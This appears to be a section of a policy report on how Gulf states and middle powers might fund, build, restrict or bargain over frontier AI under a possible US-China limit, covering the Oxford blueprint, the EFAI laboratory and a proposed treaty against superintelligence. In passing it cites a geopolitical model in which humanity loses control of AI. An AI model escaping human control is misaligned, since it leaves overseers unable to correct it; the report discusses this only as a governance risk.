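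Gulf states could finance a rival frontier AI project abroad, avoiding the limits on data centres at home. The Emirati fund MGX is already a partner in the planned Fouju campus, which would buy its chips under France's export status rather than the UAE's. A Gulf fund that paid for a French or South Korean frontier model would also not need to bring researchers to the Gulf.

On paper, the UAE could afford Leicht's frontier effort, which would cost about $125 billion a year. The UAE says it will invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year. That promise is hard to take literally, since $140 billion is roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output. The war has also reduced the oil that Gulf states can ship, and they have to repair and defend what Iran has hit.

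The funds have other reasons for caution. MGX holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a successful rival would make those shares less valuable. France might not need an Emirati licence for its chips, but the UAE would still need American air defence. Washington could link that defence to the funds' investments without writing a new export rule.

The Gulf states have dealt with both American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers, buying from whichever side offered more. Baloch describes this as a deliberate strategy and compares it to the non-aligned movement of the Cold War. The UAE has now largely given it up. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its options, and the Chinese company Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023.

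A joint restriction would remove the choice between American and Chinese frontier AI, but it would also make the Gulf states some of the richest customers that neither country was supplying. If Washington or Beijing wanted to cheat, a secret sale to Riyadh or Abu Dhabi would be among the most profitable ways to do it. The buyer would need few researchers because the model would be finished, but it would still need machines to run it on, and a Gulf state that bought from China could lose its American chips. China also offers no substitute for American bases in a war with Iran.

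### Whether Gulf money can escape American control

Baloch argues that legal authority over companies is the real chokepoint in frontier AI, because whoever has authority over a model's owner has authority over the model wherever it runs. He thinks capital that depends on neither Washington nor Beijing is built to "route around" this kind of control, and that the Gulf has more of this capital than almost anyone. He is a partner in an Abu Dhabi venture capital fund, so his business benefits if investors agree. But he concedes that Gulf investors have to buy their chips and frontier models from the two jurisdictions they are trying to avoid.

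The data centres now under construction support the concession more than the argument. The UAE accepted terms that tied it more closely to Washington in return for chips, and American companies will run its largest cluster. Al Otaiba says the campus could serve about half the world's population from Abu Dhabi, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants AI services to become an Emirati export. Customers in Africa and South Asia who bought those services would depend on a supplier that Washington could shut down, even if they never dealt with an American company.

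The Gulf states' money has improved their bargaining position. In July the UAE persuaded Washington to drop a licence requirement because of its defence ties, which few countries have done. If Holland & Knight is right about the November rule, though, Washington narrowed the exemption after only about four months. Baloch's argument could become stronger as chips accumulate in the region, or if Chinese factories start to make enough good AI chips to export. The accumulated chips would make a cap vulnerable even if American licensing never lapsed, because a training run can use them without further deliveries.

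The UAE might accept a cap in return for a reliable supply. In 2009 it agreed to give up enriching uranium and extracting plutonium in exchange for American cooperation on civil nuclear power. Saudi Arabia has resisted the same terms for years. It has said it would want a nuclear weapon if Iran got one, and it could make a similar argument about a frontier model.

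## Middle powers acting together

Each third country lacks something that frontier AI requires, but several countries together might have all of it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together so that stronger states could not crush them. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, applies his appeal to AI. Researchers have proposed at least three ways for middle powers to act together: training a frontier model, signing a treaty against superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers, or backing Washington against China in return for guaranteed access.

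### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025, 29 researchers and former officials, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a plan for a joint model through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing capacity, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. (Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum is not the Abecassis who co-wrote the MIRI draft.) The plan names no members and leaves that choice to the founders.

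Countries can save money by training a model together, because training costs the same however many countries use it. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues think this is the only affordable way to get a competitive model that no foreign government can withdraw. They reason that access to imported models can be cut off, open models lag behind, and countries that each fund their own developer duplicate spending.

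Researchers counted about 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. They also relied on planned European machines, especially five EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. They concluded that existing, planned and "within-reach" capacity would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment.

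Developers rarely publish the compute behind their newest models, so anyone checking this claim has to estimate it. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4, a frontier run in late 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 operations. The table assumes that every chip runs at half its rated speed and that the gigafactories buy chips that are 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Chips working on one model | Time to match Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | Time to match a late-2026 run (4 × 10^27) |
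|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany (about 24,000) | 16 months | 11 years |
| G7 without the United States, October 2025 (79,000) | 5 months | 3 years |
| Five gigafactories (500,000) | 9 days | 11 weeks |

The claim was roughly right for the frontier of 2025, assuming six governments gave all their known chips to one project. A year later, the same chips were far too few. The count of 79,000 probably misses many chips because it covers only clusters that Epoch AI could identify, but even three times as many would still need about a year.

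The plan therefore depends on the gigafactories, which are late. The European Commission opened the tender for them only on 30 July 2026, according to Brookings. The Commission is offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites and hopes for at least €20 billion from investors. To meet the 2027 date, the winners would have to raise the money and finish building within 17 months of the tender's opening. If five sites opened at the end of 2028 and the frontier had kept growing fourfold a year, the five together would need more than three years to match it. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that all of these plans also assume American companies will be allowed to keep selling chips to Europe.

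### What it would cost and who would do the work

Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the largest cluster will cost $20.6 billion. A partnership that built one leading cluster each year from 2025 to 2028 would spend about $40 billion. Leicht estimated that a joint effort by allied democracies would cost $500 billion over four years, more than ten times as much.

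Much of the difference arises because the blueprint's costs are for single runs and single clusters and leave out salaries, while leading laboratories may pay for several such projects a year. The projection also assumes that past trends will continue, and Epoch AI, which supplied some of the data, warns that the method has significant limitations. Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while the blueprint's figure for that year is $1.1 billion.

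The blueprint's best-known number is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The ranking uses Google Scholar profiles with the label "machine learning". The 87 can include both a French researcher at a Californian company and an American at a university in Toronto. Citations also favour people who wrote influential papers years ago over engineers who can keep a training run going on 100,000 chips. The number shows that a large pool of talent has some tie to a bridge power, but not how many of these people would move.

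Abecassis and colleagues expect good salaries, frontier-scale machines and public oversight to bring some researchers home, and they mention researchers' growing unease about corporate laboratories. A US-China cap would help the partnership more than any of these, because it would end frontier work at the researchers' current employers.

### CERN, Airbus and the capability club

The blueprint cites CERN and Airbus as evidence that governments can run large technical projects together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has operated since 1954. It has no competitors and sells no product. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, share one main site near Geneva and publish the results.

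Airbus is the closer precedent for entering a market that Americans dominated. French and German companies founded it in 1970, Spanish and British ones joined later, and governments lent it money to develop aircraft. It took until 2003 to deliver more airliners than Boeing. Boeing's technology was advancing slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, but frontier AI is moving too fast for that unless a cap freezes it. Airbus's first aircraft flew with American engines, much as a European model would run on American chips. The United States began a trade case over Airbus's subsidies in 2004 and imposed tariffs in 2019. Washington would have stronger reasons to object to a rival in AI.

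ECFR's "club" would be looser than either and would include the EU and economies such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would link their national research programmes and look for cheaper ways to reach the frontier, for example through AI that understands the physical world. The EU would let other members use its gigafactories for a fee and in exchange for time on theirs. Members would also offer the results to poorer countries, which now choose between American and Chinese products.

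The club could start sooner than a joint laboratory because no government would have to give up its own programme. But a frontier training run needs many chips that are in one place or very well connected, and exchange agreements would not provide that. ECFR also advises leaving regulation until later, since most of these governments care more about innovation. If the club followed that advice, it would become more capable without any agreed position on limiting frontier AI.

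### The laboratory that seven governments have launched

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the French president's office called a landmark venture in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). This non-profit laboratory will belong to a consortium of states, which others can join. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

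The first phase is worth more than €1 billion, but not all of it is cash. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that private partners, including the American chip company AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors in public computing centres, but have not said which centres or how they would divide the hours.

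That allowance equals about 11,400 chips running all year. If these were H100s at half speed, they would perform 1.8 × 10^26 operations a year. They would pass the MIRI ceiling in two days and California's frontier threshold in seven months, but a training run at the estimated late-2026 frontier would take them 22 years. EFAI does not plan such a run. Its founders want it to study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science. This is closer to the club's idea of a cheaper route than to the blueprint's general-purpose model.

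Other joint steps are narrower. In October CERN and Mistral agreed to build a model trained on particle collisions but published no budget or timetable, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Mistral and ASML promised in December to develop European computing capacity together, Hürriyet Daily News reports. No group of governments has yet committed the money for a joint frontier model.

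### Who pays, who hosts and who controls release

The governments could afford the programme if they agreed to share the cost. Leicht's estimate implies that it would cost $125 billion a year. If the EU and the six other economies on the club's list divided that in proportion to national income, as CERN's members do, each would pay about 0.3 percent of GDP, less than a tenth of what NATO members have promised for core military spending. Canada would pay roughly $7 billion a year.

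Canada might see little reason to pay if the partnership published the model's weights, since Canadian companies could download the model anyway. Every other member could reason the same way. Abecassis and colleagues suggest licensing the model only to members, perhaps in proportion to what each contributes. This would make governments more willing to pay, but it would also turn the partnership into a small cartel, which countries too poor to join could resent as much as the American one.

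A larger common EU budget needs unanimous approval from member states. Brookings suggests a European bond for AI and expects a legal fight over it. It also suggests that members promise to buy from the joint project for hospitals, power grids and other sensitive uses, which would give the project income before it had a competitive product. EFAI avoids the unanimity requirement by starting with seven willing states, but has a far smaller budget.

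Countries can divide the funding of a shared AI project more easily than the hosting, because the host gets the jobs and the power to close the site. Brookings describes EU members competing over where to put the machines and whose company should lead. Airbus dealt with this by spreading production over several countries, but training a model gets slower as the chips move further apart. The blueprint proposes a few core facilities, too few for every member to host one, and lets the others contribute in kind. In-kind contributions may cause delays. At ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, the partners supply most of the parts themselves, and an experiment once due to start in 2016 is now due in the 2030s.

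Control over the model's release matters most to a US-China limit. The blueprint lets the founders choose whether to license the model, run it centrally for members or publish it. EFAI's founders say they favour open science but have set no rules on publishing weights. Abecassis and colleagues see it as an advantage that members' differing interests would make it hard for a partnership to withhold technology. That is reassuring to a customer who fears a repeat of June, but much less so if the partnership trains a model that is dangerous to release and one member wants to publish it.

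### A third frontier developer and the US-China limit

A working partnership among middle powers would badly weaken a US-China restriction on access to frontier AI, because customers that the two countries had excluded could buy from a publicly funded supplier instead. The United States and China could respond by cutting off the partnership's chips, but this would hurt their own suppliers in Europe, Japan and South Korea.

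A cap would remove the blueprint's main weakness, because the partnership would not have to keep up with a moving frontier. Suppose the cap froze the frontier at 4 × 10^27 operations and the partnership had only the 79,000 chips of October 2025. If it started training immediately, it would need more than three years to produce a matching model. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it could wait 14 months, train for 11 and match the frontier about two years after the cap began.

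The partnership might also make a cap easier to negotiate. Washington and Beijing would have one large laboratory to inspect instead of half a dozen national programmes, and its owners would include governments that already want rules on frontier AI. These governments would presumably ask for a vote on the limit as a condition of joining. Under the MIRI draft that would mean a veto, which the two powers might prefer to having a third developer outside the agreement.

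### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Amadori and colleagues want middle powers to prevent superintelligence instead of building their own frontier AI, and to begin before either superpower agrees. They base this on a companion model, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which assumes that AI will eventually automate AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, and its lead would keep growing.

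In that model, the superpowers race until one of them permanently dominates the world, a state that is falling behind attacks first, or humanity loses control of AI. Middle powers cannot win the race or stop it alone. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay it by withholding equipment and chips, but the superpowers would probably develop their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be hard to believe because it would be vague and suicidal.

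The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", the model's term for allying with one superpower and hoping for the best. The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects the sovereignty of a country that can no longer resist it. If these four outcomes were independent and each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all four would be 41 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but a government would need to be very confident of every outcome to consider the wager safe.

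Under the proposed treaty, members would accept inspections and limits on AI research similar to those in the MIRI draft. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. A non-member that pursued dangerous research would face penalties that increased with each agreed line it crossed, from targeted sanctions to embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would act at the same time so that the target could not retaliate against one of them alone.

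This argument depends heavily on the model's assumption that the leaders' advantage will keep growing. If progress slows before AI can automate research, followers can keep copying the leaders, and cutting off trade would be a very expensive response to a smaller danger. The model's brief treatment of that case includes risks such as weapons that could undermine nuclear deterrence, extreme concentration of power and mass manipulation. Another is that middle powers would lose diplomatic influence if American and Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

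### How large the coalition would have to be

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, no signatory would have to impose penalties, so signing early would carry little risk. Approximate figures for 2025 show that the output threshold is easy to meet but the population threshold is not.

| Possible members | Share of world output | Share of world population |
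|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same with India | 34% | 27% |
| The same without India, but with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% |

India could therefore come close to deciding whether the treaty took effect, and its government has shown little interest in limits based on fear of superintelligence.

Amadori and colleagues expect growth to feed on itself after that, because staying out becomes more expensive as the coalition gets bigger. But the same trade rules make joining expensive while it is small. Let V be the value of a country's AI trade and m the share of that trade it does with members. Outside the treaty the country loses m × V, and inside it loses (1 − m) × V, so on trade alone it gains by joining only when

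m > 1/2

At 20 percent, members would lose four times as much as non-members. They would have to be concerned enough about superintelligence to accept the extra loss, probably for a long time. Most middle powers buy their frontier models from American companies, so the coalition's share of their AI trade would be far below its share of world output.

If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all members, the United States and China would lose most of their supply of advanced chips until they could replace it. Amadori and colleagues think that each superpower would then have a reason to join before its rival, since the one left outside would face isolation. They concede that this depends on acting early, because a government that believed superintelligence was close might accept a temporary economic collapse to get it first.

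If the treaty worked, it could lead to a US-China limit that neither government now wants. It could also extend an existing limit to more countries, because those most able to break a cap would have agreed to inspections and to punishing outsiders. It would not help an access restriction, because its members would have to treat leading countries that kept building as violators.

So far, governments have only issued a statement. Twenty-two leaders endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian plan of September 2026, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before release and a possible UN institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The plan is not binding and does not define the thresholds. Britain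 and France did not sign it. In October, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), the commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest a milder use of trade, in which middle powers could admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted testing and independent audits. PYMNTS reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by late October. Companies could comply without their governments' consent, and customers would keep access to the models. But safety tests before release would not by themselves limit what anyone may build.

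Middle powers could also help administer a limit that other countries had agreed to. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, lists neutral verification among their possible roles. Europe or India would accept inspectors from Finland or Singapore more readily than American and Chinese ones, and each superpower might trust them more than the other's inspectors.

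### Support for Washington, at a price

Some analysts think middle powers should choose a side and negotiate hard over the terms. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson assumes that the United States needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support to beat China. He argues that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should help Washington and insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. He advises them against building their own frontier models because he thinks they would struggle to catch up.

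Access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers, customers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to whoever provides those other things. In the companion model, almost the opposite happens, and the leader's advantage only grows. Chatham House also thinks alignment can work from a position of strength, and calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

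Davidson accepts that a promise from Washington is not enough. If the United States refused access, he proposes that the allies threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, an idea he admits is far outside mainstream politics today. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, which they could use if Washington broke the deal. Finally, he says they should ask that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help one country crush another. He acknowledges that this last step might require the United States to hand power to AI irrevocably, and that outsiders would find it extremely hard to verify.

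A US-China limit and this plan would undermine each other. Washington values the allies' support because it is competing with Beijing, and their threat to buy from China instead works only while China is willing to sell them something as good. If the two powers restricted access together, the threat would fail. If the allies had already helped the United States to a large lead, Washington would have less reason to agree to a limit. Davidson wants middle powers to demand a pause if American dominance looks imminent, but he expects Washington might refuse.

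The plan would also split the outsiders. Countries with guarantees would have little reason to build national models as insurance and might accept an access restriction that exempted them. Countries without guarantees would turn to Beijing or join the fringe. A cap could survive this split as long as each superpower made its own partners comply, but a restriction that favoured one group would give the other a permanent grievance.

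Bargaining as a bloc would be the hardest part. A country that signs early and alone can get good terms, as the UAE did, and each separate deal leaves the remaining countries with less to offer. The threat to supply China would need nearly all the chokepoint countries, and Taiwan is the least able to join in. It relies on the United States for protection against China, so Washington would have little reason to believe a Taiwanese threat. A government can begin Davidson's milder measures on its own, such as hosting American data centres and using American models widely. He wants governments to start soon, because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead.
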